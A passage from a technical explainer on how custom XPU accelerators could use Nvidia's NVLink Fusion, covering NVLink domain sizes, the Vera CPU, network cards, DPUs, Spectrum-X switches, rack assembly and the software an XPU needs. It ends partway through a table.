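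Operators can work around this by processing fewer tokens at once, which shortens the transfers but leaves the accelerators less busy. They can also split the tokens into two batches and process one while the other is in transit, a method that Patel and colleagues describe for systems that pair GPUs with LPUs. Neither helps much when the transfers take far longer than the computation.

SHARP does little for dispatch, because each accelerator receives different tokens and there are no values to sum. Nvidia's slides give the doubled speed only for all-reduce, although Tom's Hardware says the switches' arithmetic speeds up this all-to-all traffic too. The switches also can't solve uneven demand. If most tokens go to experts on the same few accelerators, the links into those accelerators fill up while others have spare capacity.

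Splitting a single layer over many chips creates less traffic but makes SHARP more useful. With the same 256 tokens and two bytes per number, each accelerator has 3.6 megabytes of partial results to add to those of the other accelerators. Over NVLink 5, an all-reduce among 72 accelerators takes about 8 microseconds without SHARP and 4 with it. If the model needs two all-reduces per layer, SHARP saves about half a millisecond per token.

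### Nvidia's performance evidence

Nvidia's best evidence for the large NVLink domain is an August 2026 post that compares its GB300 NVL72 rack with its B300, a GPU of the same generation that it normally sells in servers of eight. Both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. When each user received between 70 and 100 tokens per second, the rack produced more than ten times as many tokens per GPU as the B300.

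The GPUs are so similar that most of the difference probably comes from the network. The result also fits the rough calculation above, in which traffic over a scale-out network makes such speeds hard to reach. But Nvidia gave the tenfold figure only for the middle of its chart. A ratio like this grows very large wherever the weaker system nears its top speed, so it doesn't describe the average advantage. Requests of 1,000 tokens are also shorter than those of many AI agents, for which the accelerator may spend more of its time reading memory.

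For XPUs, the comparison supports the general point that 72 well-connected accelerators can run a mixture-of-experts model much better than groups of eight. An XPU might not become ten times as fast on NVLink, because it may have less memory or slower arithmetic, and its software won't have had years of tuning for NVLink. Most hyperscalers that design their own accelerators would also compare NVLink with another large scale-up network, which Nvidia's test doesn't include.

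Nvidia claims a third of the latency and ten times the packet rate of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" for transfers between XPUs. That is a weak baseline, because ESUN and UALink over Ethernet are more likely alternatives for a new XPU.

The value of lower latency also depends on how fast the model has to answer. Suppose each transfer has a fixed delay of 3 microseconds over Ethernet and 1 microsecond over NVLink. For a model with 60 dispatches and 60 combines per token, NVLink would save 0.24 milliseconds per token. A user who receives 100 tokens per second waits 10 milliseconds for each one and would hardly notice the difference. At 1,000 tokens per second, the same saving is almost a quarter of the 1 millisecond available for each token.

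Nvidia points customers to two independent tests of its GPU racks, AgentX (run with SemiAnalysis) and AgentPerf (run with the testing firm Artificial Analysis). It claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia also says the cloud company CoreWeave measured ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on a Grace Blackwell rack when running DeepSeek-R1.

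These tests are weak evidence about the switches, because both generations connect 72 GPUs. NVLink's production speed rose by only two thirds between them, so most of a tenfold or thirtyfold gain must come from the chips, number formats and software. Nobody appears to have published measurements of an XPU on NVLink.

### Larger domains

With one link from each accelerator to each switch chip, a domain can't have more accelerators than a chip has ports. To connect more, Nvidia can build chips with more ports or add a second layer of switches. In a two-layer network, data going to another rack passes through a switch in the source rack, one in the upper layer and one in the destination rack, and the extra steps add delay. Traffic between racks will also be slower than traffic inside them unless the upper layer has as much bandwidth as the accelerators below it.

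Patel and colleagues describe Nvidia's plans as of March 2026. Oberon is the current type of rack, and Kyber is its larger successor. Rubin Ultra and Feynman are the GPU generations after Rubin.

| System | Generation | Racks | NVLink connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Rubin, Rubin Ultra, Feynman | 1 Oberon | Copper |
| NVL144 | Rubin Ultra, Feynman | 1 Kyber | Copper |
| NVL288 | Rubin Ultra | 2 Kyber | Copper |
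| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra | 8 Oberon | Copper inside racks, optics between them |
| NVL1152 | Feynman | 8 Kyber | Copper inside racks, optics between them |

Nvidia was expected to build the NVL576 only in small numbers, for testing. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has built a working prototype called Polyphe from older GB200 hardware. The "up to 1,152" that Nvidia advertises to NVLink Fusion customers comes from the NVL1152. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* puts the Feynman generation in 2028.

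The 2025 slides use some of the names in this list for different systems because Nvidia was then counting dies, and a Rubin GPU has two main dies in one package. The slides' "NVL144" with 260 TB/s is therefore today's NVL72 (260 ÷ 3.6 = 72). Their "NVL576" was a single Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each, which Nvidia now calls the NVL144. The new NVL576 has 576 packages in eight racks, four times as many packages as the old one.

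The larger change is the use of optics for NVLink. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap listed co-packaged optics (CPO) only for its Ethernet switches. The 2026 plan puts them on NVLink switches to connect racks, while accelerators still connect to those switches over copper. Patel and colleagues attribute the continued use of copper to the cost, reliability and manufacturing problems of putting optics next to the accelerator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that the NVL1152 would be "all CPO", but a post on Nvidia's technical blog described optical links only between racks. If the post is right, an XPU in an NVL1152 would not need optics in its own package, leaving Marvell less to supply there.

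The schedule is also in doubt. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relayed a SemiAnalysis report that problems with the midplane, the circuit board that replaces much of the cabling, had delayed the rack. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. A week later, Nvidia said its roadmap was "intact" but did not address the reported delay, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*.

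An XPU ordered from Marvell in 2026 would arrive around 2028, when Kyber might only just be available. The XPU's designers can count on a domain of 72, but would be taking a risk if the chip needed 144 or more to be competitive.

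## What do Nvidia's Vera CPU, network cards, DPUs and Spectrum-X switches do?

Nvidia's NVLink switches connect the accelerators inside a rack, but an XPU also needs a processor to give it work and a connection to other racks, storage and users. Nvidia sells the Vera CPU, ConnectX network cards, BlueField DPUs and Spectrum-X Ethernet switches for these jobs. A customer can replace any of them. Nvidia's August 2025 slides on NVLink Fusion mark the CPU, the network card or DPU, and the Ethernet switch as places for a custom part, but show no alternative to the NVLink switch.

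| Product | Current version | Main figures | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Vera | 88 cores, up to 1.5 TB of memory | A custom CPU with NVLink-C2C, or another CPU over PCIe |
| ConnectX | ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s per card | Another company's network card, or a custom one |
| BlueField | BlueField-4 | 800 Gb/s, 64 CPU cores | Another company's DPU, or a custom one |
| Spectrum-X | Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s per switch | Another Ethernet switch, such as Marvell's Teralynx T100 |

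### What Vera does for an accelerator

An accelerator is fast at arithmetic but can't run an operating system or schedule jobs. In a chat service, the host CPU receives each user's text, splits it into tokens and groups the requests into batches. It places the input in the accelerator's memory and queues the programs for the accelerator to run. It then turns the tokens that come back into text and sends it to the users. The accelerator sits idle if it finishes a batch before the CPU has prepared the next one.

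AI agents add to the CPU's work. A coding agent writes a program, and a CPU compiles and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty code from doing harm. The model cannot continue until it has the result. Developers use the same loop in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures at tasks. Nvidia wrote in March 2026 that some of these CPU jobs finish too late to influence the next training step, which wastes the tokens used for them.

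A faster CPU shortens only the CPU's part of the loop. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds to do a task, 6 on the accelerator and 4 on the CPU. A CPU that is 1.5 times as fast reduces the total to about 8.7 seconds (6 + 4 ÷ 1.5), and no CPU could reduce it below 6 seconds.

Nvidia prioritized the speed of each Vera core over the number of cores. According to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, Vera has 88 cores that run Arm software, and each core can run two threads. The two threads get separate shares of the core's circuits, so a busy thread slows the other less than it would on most CPUs. All the cores sit on one die and share a 164-megabyte cache. Vera's LPDDR5X memory, a low-power type common in phones and laptops, delivers up to 1.2 TB/s, or about 14 GB/s per core. Operators can set the chip's power limit between 250 and 450 watts.

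### Why shared memory helps

Nvidia lists three uses for memory that the CPU and the accelerator share over NVLink-C2C. The accelerator can move part of its KV cache out of HBM and keep several models accessible, and the CPU can prepare the next input where the accelerator can read it directly.

How practical this is depends on the link's speed. Suppose a user returns to a long conversation whose KV cache takes up 90 gigabytes of Vera's memory. The accelerator could fetch it in 0.1 seconds over C2C, at 0.9 TB/s each way, compared with 0.7 seconds over a 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 connection. With coherent memory, the accelerator could also read just the parts it needs without copying the whole cache.

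Vera's memory can be slower than the links, though. In Nvidia's design, two accelerators share one Vera, whose memory delivers only 1.2 TB/s in total. If both read from it at once, each can get at most 0.6 TB/s, minus whatever Vera's own cores use.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that Vera can connect over C2C to any chip that implements the link. An XPU without C2C could use PCIe, as the GPUs in Nvidia's HGX Rubin NVL8 systems do.

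Vera supports confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a chip works on it. Nvidia explained in July 2026 that Vera encrypts data on the C2C link and can include an outside device in a protected virtual machine, but only if the device supports TDISP, a standard for secure connections between virtual machines and hardware. A hyperscaler that wants to offer this protection on its XPU would have to plan for it early in the design.

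### How Vera compares with x86 CPUs

In March 2026, Nvidia claimed that Vera ran AI agents' sandboxes up to 1.5 times as fast as x86 CPUs when every core was busy. It compared Vera with AMD's EPYC Turin and Intel's Xeon 6 on compilers, scripting tools and similar software. By June, it had raised the claim to 1.8 times. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia supported the higher figure with selected tests from the SPEC CPU 2026 suite. Vera was close to 1.8 times as fast on tests resembling agents' work and about 1.5 times as fast on data processing. Nvidia ran the tests itself and described them as proxies for real workloads.

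The Linux benchmarking site Phoronix ran the first outside tests in May. HotHardware reported that Vera was, on average, about 11% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P. The tests were not fully independent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, Phoronix ran them at Nvidia's headquarters, Nvidia limited them to the uses it targets, and Phoronix could not measure power efficiency.

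AMD reached the opposite conclusion in June. Its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) estimates that a 100-kilowatt rack of its 192-core EPYC 9965 would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Veras. AMD estimated Vera's performance without testing it, by multiplying its old results for Grace, Vera's predecessor, by 1.63, the average improvement in Phoronix's tests. It estimated power use from the chips' rated limits and assumptions about other components.

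AMD's numbers imply that each EPYC 9965 core is about 28% faster than a Vera core (2.37 ÷ 0.85 to adjust for the smaller number of servers, then ÷ 2.18 for the larger number of cores). This is hard to reconcile with Phoronix's code-compiling tests, where Vera beat every other server chip per core in one test and lost only to the EPYC 9575F in another. AMD's average probably understates Vera's performance on the jobs that coding agents run most. But the average also includes web serving and databases, which spread easily over many cores, and a 192-core chip may well be better for those.

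The benchmarks matter less if the customer runs the agents' tools on separate servers. The host CPU then mainly moves data and schedules work, so its memory and connections matter more than its cores. In that case, a hyperscaler with its own CPU, or with a lot of software compiled for x86, could reasonably give up Vera. In August 2026, Nvidia quoted Intel's Tim Wilson as saying that NVLink Fusion lets customers choose the CPU architecture that suits their workloads.

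### How ConnectX moves data between racks

In an ordinary network transfer, the operating system uses the CPU to copy the data into a buffer and cut it into packets. The receiving system's CPU then copies the data again for the program that needs it. At 800 gigabits per second, this copying would occupy many CPU cores. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets the network cards handle the transfer instead.

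Suppose XPU A has to send a block of results to XPU B in another rack.

1. Software on both servers tells the network cards which parts of the XPUs' memory they may use. B's server sends A's server the address of its memory region and a key that grants access to it.
2. A program on A's server gives its card a short order that contains the two addresses, the length of the block and the key.
3. A's card reads the block directly from A's memory, cuts it into packets and sends them.
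4. B's card checks the key and writes the data directly into B's memory.
5. The cards report that the transfer is complete, and B can use the data.

Software prepares the memory regions once and can then reuse them for many transfers. Nvidia calls the version for its own accelerators GPUDirect RDMA. An XPU needs a driver that gives the network card the same kind of access to the XPU's HBM.

RDMA began on specialized networks such as InfiniBand, which ConnectX cards still support. On Ethernet, the cards use RoCE v2 (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), which puts RDMA messages inside ordinary internet packets so standard switches can forward them.

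Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 SuperNIC* datasheet, from November 2025, lists a bandwidth of 800 gigabits per second for each card. ("SuperNIC" is Nvidia's name for a network card designed for AI traffic.) The datasheet also lists up to 1.6 terabits per second for each Rubin GPU, which requires two cards and equals 0.2 TB/s each way. NVLink 6 carries nine times as much at its advertised 1.8 TB/s each way, and 7.5 times as much at the reduced speed of 1.5 TB/s that Nvidia now specifies for Rubin. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, each accelerator needed 430 microseconds to send a layer's data over an 800-gigabit link. Two cards would reduce that to about 215 microseconds, still far longer than NVLink would take.

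The ConnectX network cards affect the choice between C2C and PCIe for linking the XPU to Vera. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia connects these cards to Vera's PCIe lanes. Vera has 96 of these lanes when paired with Rubin. If each card uses 16, the four cards for two accelerators take 64, which leaves 32 for the DPU and storage. With this layout, data from another rack would pass through Vera and over C2C to the accelerator, but no program on the CPU has to handle it.

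An XPU with only a 16-lane PCIe Gen 6 connection to Vera could not use two cards fully in this layout, because the cards can deliver 200 GB/s and the connection carries 128 GB/s. The designers would have to give the XPU more PCIe lanes or connect the cards directly to it.

A customer can also use another network card. Nvidia's datasheet for Vera lists "any compatible PCIe NIC" as an option. Broadcom sells a card for AI networks called Thor Ultra, and Marvell designs custom cards. The customer would still have RDMA, since RoCE is not exclusive to Nvidia, but could lose functions that depend on a ConnectX card working with a BlueField DPU or a Spectrum-X switch.

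### What BlueField takes off the CPU

Cloud companies usually divide data-center traffic into two kinds. ConnectX cards carry "east-west" traffic, which flows between accelerators. The DPU handles "north-south" traffic, which connects the accelerators' servers with users, storage and management systems.

BlueField-4 is in effect a small server in front of the main one. It combines a ConnectX-9 network interface with a 64-core version of the Grace CPU and up to 128 gigabytes of its own memory, according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. Nvidia wrote in July that BlueField-4 has twice the network bandwidth, up to six times the computing performance and four times the memory of BlueField-3.

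The DPU can take over tasks such as network storage, so the host CPU doesn't have to run any of the storage network's software. It can imitate a local solid-state drive, which lets the operating system read and write files as if the drive were inside the server. When a program asks for a file, the DPU fetches it over the network from a storage system, decrypts it and checks it for errors.

Nvidia presented speeds for BlueField-4 at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, as ServeTheHome reported in *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Using 16 of its 64 cores, the DPU handled 20 million storage operations per second. If each operation moved 4 kilobytes, a common size in such tests, that would be about 655 gigabits per second, most of the DPU's 800-gigabit network bandwidth. Nvidia also reported 1.6 terabits per second with eight cores, which is twice that bandwidth and so probably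 includes traffic in both directions.

### How BlueField separates tenants

A cloud company that rents out accelerators has to keep its customers from accessing each other's data. This is hardest with bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the operating system, so a malicious customer could change any network rule that the server's own software enforces. The DPU has its own processor and operating system, so the cloud company can enforce the rules there, where the customer can't change them.

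DPUs have long protected north-south traffic this way. With BlueField-4, Nvidia extended the protection to the east-west network through a design called Astra. According to Nvidia, a dedicated connection runs from the DPU to each ConnectX-9 card in a Vera Rubin compute tray. The cloud company's software on the DPU sets rules for every card, such as which other servers a tenant may reach. The cards enforce these rules in hardware, and the tenant can send and receive data but can't change the settings.

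The data bypasses the DPU, which would be far too slow to carry it. Each tray has 7.2 terabits per second of bandwidth, with 1.6 for each of its four accelerators and 0.8 for the DPU. At Hot Chips, Nvidia argued that the alternative, a separate CPU and memory for each network card, would use four times as much power. Nvidia chose the design it used for this comparison, and a cloud company might find a cheaper one.

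A hyperscaler needs the kind of separation Astra provides if it rents whole XPU servers to outside customers, but less so if it uses the XPUs only for its own models. The DPU would still handle storage and management in that case. Nvidia has described Astra for its own Vera Rubin trays, so a tray with XPUs would need the same dedicated connections to use it. A customer who replaces the ConnectX cards would probably have to give up Astra or build an equivalent.

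Other DPUs are available, including the E1 from Xsight Labs. ServeTheHome expected BlueField-4 to be much faster than the E1 because Nvidia's DPU has a newer type of core, but it did not test the two.

### Storage for long conversations

BlueField also helps store KV caches that no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. A KV cache has to be available quickly, but the model can recompute it from the text if it is lost. Ordinary storage systems keep several copies of all data and check them regularly, and much of that work is unnecessary for a KV cache.

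Nvidia's CMX, introduced in January 2026 as Inference Context Memory Storage, is a layer of flash storage only for KV caches. Many servers share it over Ethernet. The table shows where it fits among the other places to store a KV cache, with Nvidia's stated access times.

| Location | Access time | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's HBM | Nanoseconds | Conversations in progress |
| CPU memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | Overflow from HBM |
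| Drives in the server or rack | Microseconds | Conversations likely to resume soon |
| CMX | Between the rows above and below | Conversations that many servers may need |
| General shared storage | Milliseconds | Old conversations and records |

If a model stores 100 kilobytes for each token, a million-token conversation has a 100-gigabyte cache, which an 800-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in about one second. Recomputing that cache would take 20 seconds on a system that processes 50,000 input tokens per second. Software can also hide part of the transfer delay by starting to move the cache before the accelerator needs it.

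Two different chips with the BlueField-4 name take part in the transfer. The DPU next to the accelerators requests the data, and BlueField-4 STX manages the flash drives on the storage side. STX contains a Vera CPU instead of Grace, according to Nvidia's June 2026 overview of CMX. In January, Nvidia still described the whole platform with the 64-core Grace version, so it appears to have since chosen a stronger processor for storage.

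Nvidia claims that CMX allows up to five times as many tokens per second as traditional storage, with up to five times the power efficiency, but it doesn't specify the model, storage system or conversation length for the comparison. The gain must also depend heavily on how often users and agents return to old conversations, because the cache saves work only when it is reused, so CMX would do little for an operator with mostly short, separate requests.

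Nvidia also offers racks of this storage to NVLink Fusion customers. The hardware uses standard storage protocols, so an XPU could in principle read from it, but the software that decides where each cache goes would have to support the XPU's memory. Marvell's CXL memory expanders and photonic memory address the same shortage of space, using faster memory instead of flash.

### Why ordinary Ethernet struggles with AI traffic

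Ethernet switches normally spread traffic over several paths with a method called equal-cost multipath (ECMP). The switch uses the sender's and receiver's addresses to calculate an effectively random choice of path for each flow of data, and the whole flow takes that path. This works well for websites, because thousands of small flows even out across the paths.

Accelerators produce a few very large flows, often all at the same moment. Nvidia calls them "elephant flows," and random choice spreads them badly. If eight equal flows each pick one of eight paths at random, the chance that all of them get a path of their own is

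8! ÷ 8⁸ ≈ 0.24%

On average, about a third of the paths carry nothing, while others carry two or more flows. Two flows that share a path run at half speed. A collective operation has to wait for its slowest flow, so one shared path can halve the speed of the whole operation.

Spectrum-X uses adaptive routing to avoid this. The switch picks a path for each packet separately, giving priority to those with the shortest queues, so a large flow can use all eight paths at once. But packets on different paths may arrive out of order, and an ordinary RDMA card may treat a missing packet as lost and request it again. Nvidia's cards instead use direct data placement, which writes each packet straight to its correct position in memory, whatever the arrival order. This is why Nvidia sells the switches and cards as one system.

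Better routing can't help when too many senders want the same receiver. If ten accelerators each send 800 gigabits per second to a card that can receive 800, the card can accept only a tenth of the data. The queue in the last switch fills up, and the switch has to drop packets or make neighboring devices pause, which can delay traffic for other receivers too. Spectrum-X switches therefore measure their queues and report congestion to the sending cards. In this example, each card should slow to about 80 gigabits per second before the queue overflows.

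### Spectrum-6 and co-packaged optics

The current switch, Spectrum-6, handles 102.4 terabits per second, twice as much as its predecessor. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla would be among the first to use it.

An operator can divide Spectrum-6's capacity into 128 ports at 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports at 200 gigabits per second. More ports per switch allow a larger network with fewer layers of switches. A two-layer network in which every switch has n ports supports at most n² ÷ 2 connections at full speed, which is 8,192 with 128 ports per switch or 131,072 with 512.

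To keep the full 800 gigabits per card, the operator builds four separate networks, or planes, and each card sends a quarter of its traffic over each. If one plane has a fault, cards can move that plane's traffic to the other three. Nvidia says its multiplane design needs 1.7 times fewer switches. This matches the arithmetic for a large cluster, where a standard three-layer network needs five switch ports per connection and a two-layer network needs three (5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7).

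Nvidia sells Spectrum-6 with sockets for plug-in optical modules or with co-packaged optics. It claims the co-packaged version is five times as power-efficient and runs ten times as long between incidents, but gave no test conditions for either figure. A 128-port switch needs up to 128 plug-in modules, and a large cluster needs many thousands, so failures are frequent even if each module is reliable. One failed or slow link can hold up a whole training job.

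In this version, the co-packaged optics are in the Ethernet switch rather than on the accelerator. The ConnectX cards stay between the switch and the XPU, so the XPU's designers don't have to accommodate the optics.

### Measured gains from Spectrum-X

Nvidia ran all of the tests behind its performance claims for Spectrum-X. The clearest is a storage test on its Israel-1 supercomputer with the older Spectrum-4 switch. Nvidia first ran the network as standard RoCE v2, then turned on adaptive routing and congestion control on the same hardware, so the gains came from those Spectrum-X features. With 40 to 800 H100 GPUs, read bandwidth rose by 20% to 48% and write bandwidth by 9% to 41%, according to Blocks and Files' *Nvidia says Spectrum-X adaptive routing can boost storage fabric bandwidth*.

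At Hot Chips, Nvidia reported similar gains for reading files. Spectrum-X was 1.5 times as fast as "off-the-shelf Ethernet" for 5-gigabyte files and 1.3 times as fast for 50-gigabyte files.

In August 2026, Nvidia reported results from a simulated training step of DeepSeek-V3, a large mixture-of-experts model. Other traffic on a standard Ethernet network lengthened the step from 0.735 to 1.18 seconds and cut all-to-all bandwidth by more than 80%. Most of the step must have been computation, because an 80% drop in bandwidth makes a transfer take five times as long, while the whole step took only 60% longer. A cluster that runs one job at a time would have less of this competing traffic.

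Nvidia also advertises up to 1.6 times the "AI networking performance" of off-the-shelf Ethernet. That figure comes from Nvidia's work on Israel-1, so it predates Spectrum-6. It also covers only the network. If a job spends 20% of its time waiting for the network, making the network 1.6 times as fast speeds up the job by only about 8%. Nvidia's claim of 95% network efficiency on clusters with more than 100,000 GPUs is more relevant to a hyperscaler, but Nvidia did not name the clusters or the workloads.

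None of these tests used XPUs. The switches handle packets from XPUs and GPUs the same way, so the gains should carry over to XPUs that produce similar traffic and use Nvidia's network cards.

Other companies, including Marvell, also make switches for AI networks. Nvidia's comparisons of Spectrum-X with "off-the-shelf" Ethernet don't show how it would perform against these switches. Marvell's Teralynx T100 has about the same capacity as Nvidia's Spectrum-6. Although the March partnership assigns the Ethernet switches to Nvidia, a customer with a Marvell XPU could buy Marvell's switches instead. Nvidia's ConnectX cards would still work with them over standard RoCE, but the customer would need another way to coordinate routing and congestion control between the switches and the cards.

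## How are the parts assembled into a working rack and data center?

An NVLink Fusion rack is built like Nvidia's NVL72, with XPUs in place of the GPUs. Both use MGX, Nvidia's modular design for servers and racks. MGX fixes the size of the trays and the position of their power, cooling and network connectors, so different companies can make parts that fit together. Nvidia gave the design of its first NVL72 rack to the Open Compute Project, an industry group for sharing data-center hardware designs.

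### From the package to the rack

Assembly starts with the finished XPU package, which contains the compute die, the HBM and the NVLink chiplet.

Each board holds two accelerators and one CPU. Nvidia's Vera Rubin board has about 17,000 components, according to the company's description of its 40-rack Vera Rubin POD. The board's wiring connects the accelerators to the CPU and to the NVLink connectors at the back. An XPU needs its own board design because its pins and supply voltages will differ from a Rubin GPU's.

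Each compute tray contains two of these boards. A circuit board across the middle of the tray, called a midplane, connects them to eight ConnectX-9 network cards and one BlueField-4 DPU in removable bays at the front. The midplane replaces the cables used in the previous generation. Nvidia first said this cut tray assembly time from almost two hours to five minutes, and later said one minute.

The rack holds 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025) presents a layout for Nvidia's Blackwell racks in which the switch trays sit between a group of ten compute trays and a group of eight. Each tray is one rack unit (4.4 centimeters) high, so all 27 fit into about 1.2 meters.

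The trays have no internal cables and plug into the rack through blind-mate connectors, which align as a technician pushes the tray in, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. On the back of a Blackwell switch tray, the parts that must line up include coolant nozzles, a power contact and connectors for four cable cartridges, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA GB300 NVLink Switch Tray at NVIDIA GTC 2025*. The cartridges are ready-made blocks of copper cable that together form the spine.

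### Power and cooling

Power supplies in the rack feed a busbar, a thick metal bar that runs up the back and touches every tray. In Norton's design, the busbar carries 1,400 amperes, or about 67 kilowatts at 48 volts. A Blackwell rack can use 120 kilowatts, which takes 2,500 amperes. The busbar can probably supply that much because the rack has two groups of power supplies. If each group feeds one end of the busbar, no part of it has to carry more than about 1,250 amperes. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia has moved to liquid-cooled busbars that carry up to 5,000 amperes.

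Liquid also cools the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps water or a water-glycol mixture into vertical pipes called manifolds, which have a connection for each tray. Inside the tray, the coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips. It takes about 6 liters of water per second to remove 250 kilowatts if the water warms by 10 °C on the way through:

250,000 W ÷ (4,186 J per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 6 kg/s

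### A parts list for 72 XPUs

The table applies the NVL72 pattern to a hypothetical Marvell XPU, using the division of work from the March 2026 partnership.

| Part | Count | Supplier | Could an XPU rack differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPU package with HBM | 72 | Marvell and the customer | Yes, but 72 is the maximum for one domain |
| NVLink chiplet | 72 | Nvidia | Yes, if an XPU needs more than one |
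| Board | 36 | Customer's manufacturer | Yes |
| Vera CPU | 36 | Nvidia | Yes |
| ConnectX-9 card | 144 | Nvidia | Yes |
| BlueField-4 DPU | 18 | Nvidia | Yes |
| Compute tray | 18 | Customer's manufacturer | Yes, if trays are taller |
| NVLink switch chip | 36 | Nvidia | Unlikely |
| NVLink switch tray | 9 | Nvidia | Unlikely |
| Cable cartridge | 4 | MGX suppliers | Unlikely |
| Frame, busbar and manifolds | 1 set | MGX suppliers | Unlikely |
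| Power shelves | Depends on the load | MGX suppliers | Yes |
| Spectrum-X switches | Outside the rack | Nvidia | Depends on the data center |

The link arithmetic supports the switch-chip count, and so does an article on WWT's site by Nvidia's Kyle Aubrey, which gives four chips per tray. The counts of CPUs and network cards are the most likely to change. If the XPUs need little help from a CPU, four might share one Vera, which would halve the number of Veras to 18. If each XPU used one network card instead of two, the rack would need only 72 cards.

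Marvell's "scale-up networking" has no obvious place in this list, since Nvidia supplies the chiplet and the switches, and the MGX suppliers provide the copper between them. But Marvell could have a role like that of Astera Labs in another NVLink Fusion rack. StorageReview's *d-Matrix Raptor XPUs Join NVIDIA MGX Racks Through NVLink Fusion* reports that the chip company d-Matrix is building a rack for its Raptor XPU with connectivity from Astera Labs. The article does not identify the parts, so they could connect the XPUs to each other or to something else in the tray.

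### Fixed and open slots

Nvidia's 2025 slides listed no alternative to its NVLink switch, and racks that use NVLink still have none as of December 2026. The two XPU racks that Nvidia has described in most detail show the range of choices for the open slots.

| Slot | Amazon's Trainium4 | d-Matrix's Raptor |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | Amazon's Graviton | Nvidia's Vera |
| Network card | Amazon's EFA | Nvidia's ConnectX-9 |
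| Infrastructure processor | Amazon's Nitro | Nvidia's BlueField-4 |
| NVLink switch | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Rack design | MGX | MGX |

Nvidia wrote in its post about Trainium4 that customers can use "as little or much of the platform as they want". In theory, a customer could leave out the switches and wire a few XPUs directly to each other, as Nvidia has done with groups of four GPUs. But a group of 72 needs switches, and Nvidia has not announced an NVLink switch from any other company.

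Nvidia offers a rack for XPUs without NVLink, called MGX ETL, which it introduced in the POD description. It has the same frame, power and cooling but a different spine. One version connects up to 256 chips through Spectrum-X Ethernet, and Nvidia lists XPUs among the chips it can hold. A customer could therefore keep the MGX rack and drop the NVLink switch, but would lose NVLink's direct memory access and in-network addition.

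In October 2026, Nvidia extended its open designs to the current generation, according to Gibson's report from the Open Compute Project's summit, *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026). Open designs make it easier for other manufacturers to build compatible racks and trays, but a rack design does not include the right to make an NVLink switch chip.

Customers can also change a good deal inside the trays. Meta's Arnold and Bowman (2025) presented Catalina, a version of the NVL72 for which Meta designed its own boards. Meta did this even though it used Nvidia's GPUs. A company that uses its own XPU needs new boards anyway, so it has at least as much reason to adapt the tray.

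### The software an XPU needs

An XPU that fits the rack still can't use the network until its software works with Nvidia's. Nvidia's slides show the software layers but not who writes them, so the last column of the table is an inference from which company knows the hardware.

| Software | Job | Probable author |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and math programs | Turn a model into instructions for the XPU | Customer |
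| XPU driver | Controls the chip and its memory | Customer or Marvell |
| NVL Bridge Library | Gives the driver access to NVLink functions | Nvidia |
| Chiplet firmware | Starts and runs the NVLink ports | Nvidia |
| NCCL core | Plans transfers among many accelerators | Nvidia |
| XPU layer for NCCL | Carries out those plans on the XPU | Customer, with help from Nvidia |
| Fabric manager | Sets up addresses and routes | Nvidia, with an added XPU layer |
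| Telemetry and diagnostics | Find faulty links and parts | Nvidia for NVLink, customer for the XPU |

NCCL, the Nvidia Collective Communications Library, sits between the network and programs such as PyTorch. When a program calls NCCL to sum 72 partial results, NCCL chooses a method based on how the accelerators are connected, such as passing the numbers around in a ring or having the switches add them.

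NCCL then has to start the transfers on each chip. On a GPU, it does this with small programs that run on the GPU's cores. An XPU can't run those programs, so its developers have to write equivalents or use its DMA engines. Nvidia calls this part the XPU HAL (hardware abstraction layer), code that translates general commands into those of a particular chip. Nvidia advertises ten years of tuning in NCCL. An XPU would benefit from NCCL's methods for choosing paths, but the code that moves data on and off the chip would be new. NCCL is open source, so a customer can at least study the GPU version.

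The fabric manager runs on the switch trays. It assigns addresses to each accelerator and configures the switches to forward each request to the right place. Nvidia says customers can extend the address management to support an XPU's own memory rules.

A newly built rack would probably start up in this order:

1. A small management processor in each tray switches on the power, and Nvidia's firmware starts the chiplets.
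2. Diagnostic programs send test data over every link and report those with too many errors.
3. The fabric manager finds the XPUs and sets up the routes.
4. Each XPU's driver makes part of its memory available and learns the addresses of the others'.
5. NCCL maps the connections, and a program such as PyTorch can run a model across the rack.

Most of the customer's work comes in steps 4 and 5, and much of it can begin on simulators before the chip exists. Writing the compiler and math programs is probably the largest task. NVLink Fusion doesn't reduce this work because Nvidia's CUDA software, including its many ready-made programs, runs only on Nvidia's GPUs.

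While the rack runs, telemetry counts the errors on each link, so operators can replace a tray before a weak link fails. According to Aubrey, NVLink 6 also lets operators update the switches' software without stopping the switches, and run a rack that is only partly filled. An operator could therefore start with a few XPU trays and add more as chips arrive.

### XPU racks beside Nvidia's other racks

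Nvidia sells five kinds of rack for the Vera Rubin generation and offers all of them to NVLink Fusion customers.

| Rack | Main contents | Job beside XPU racks |
|---|---|---|
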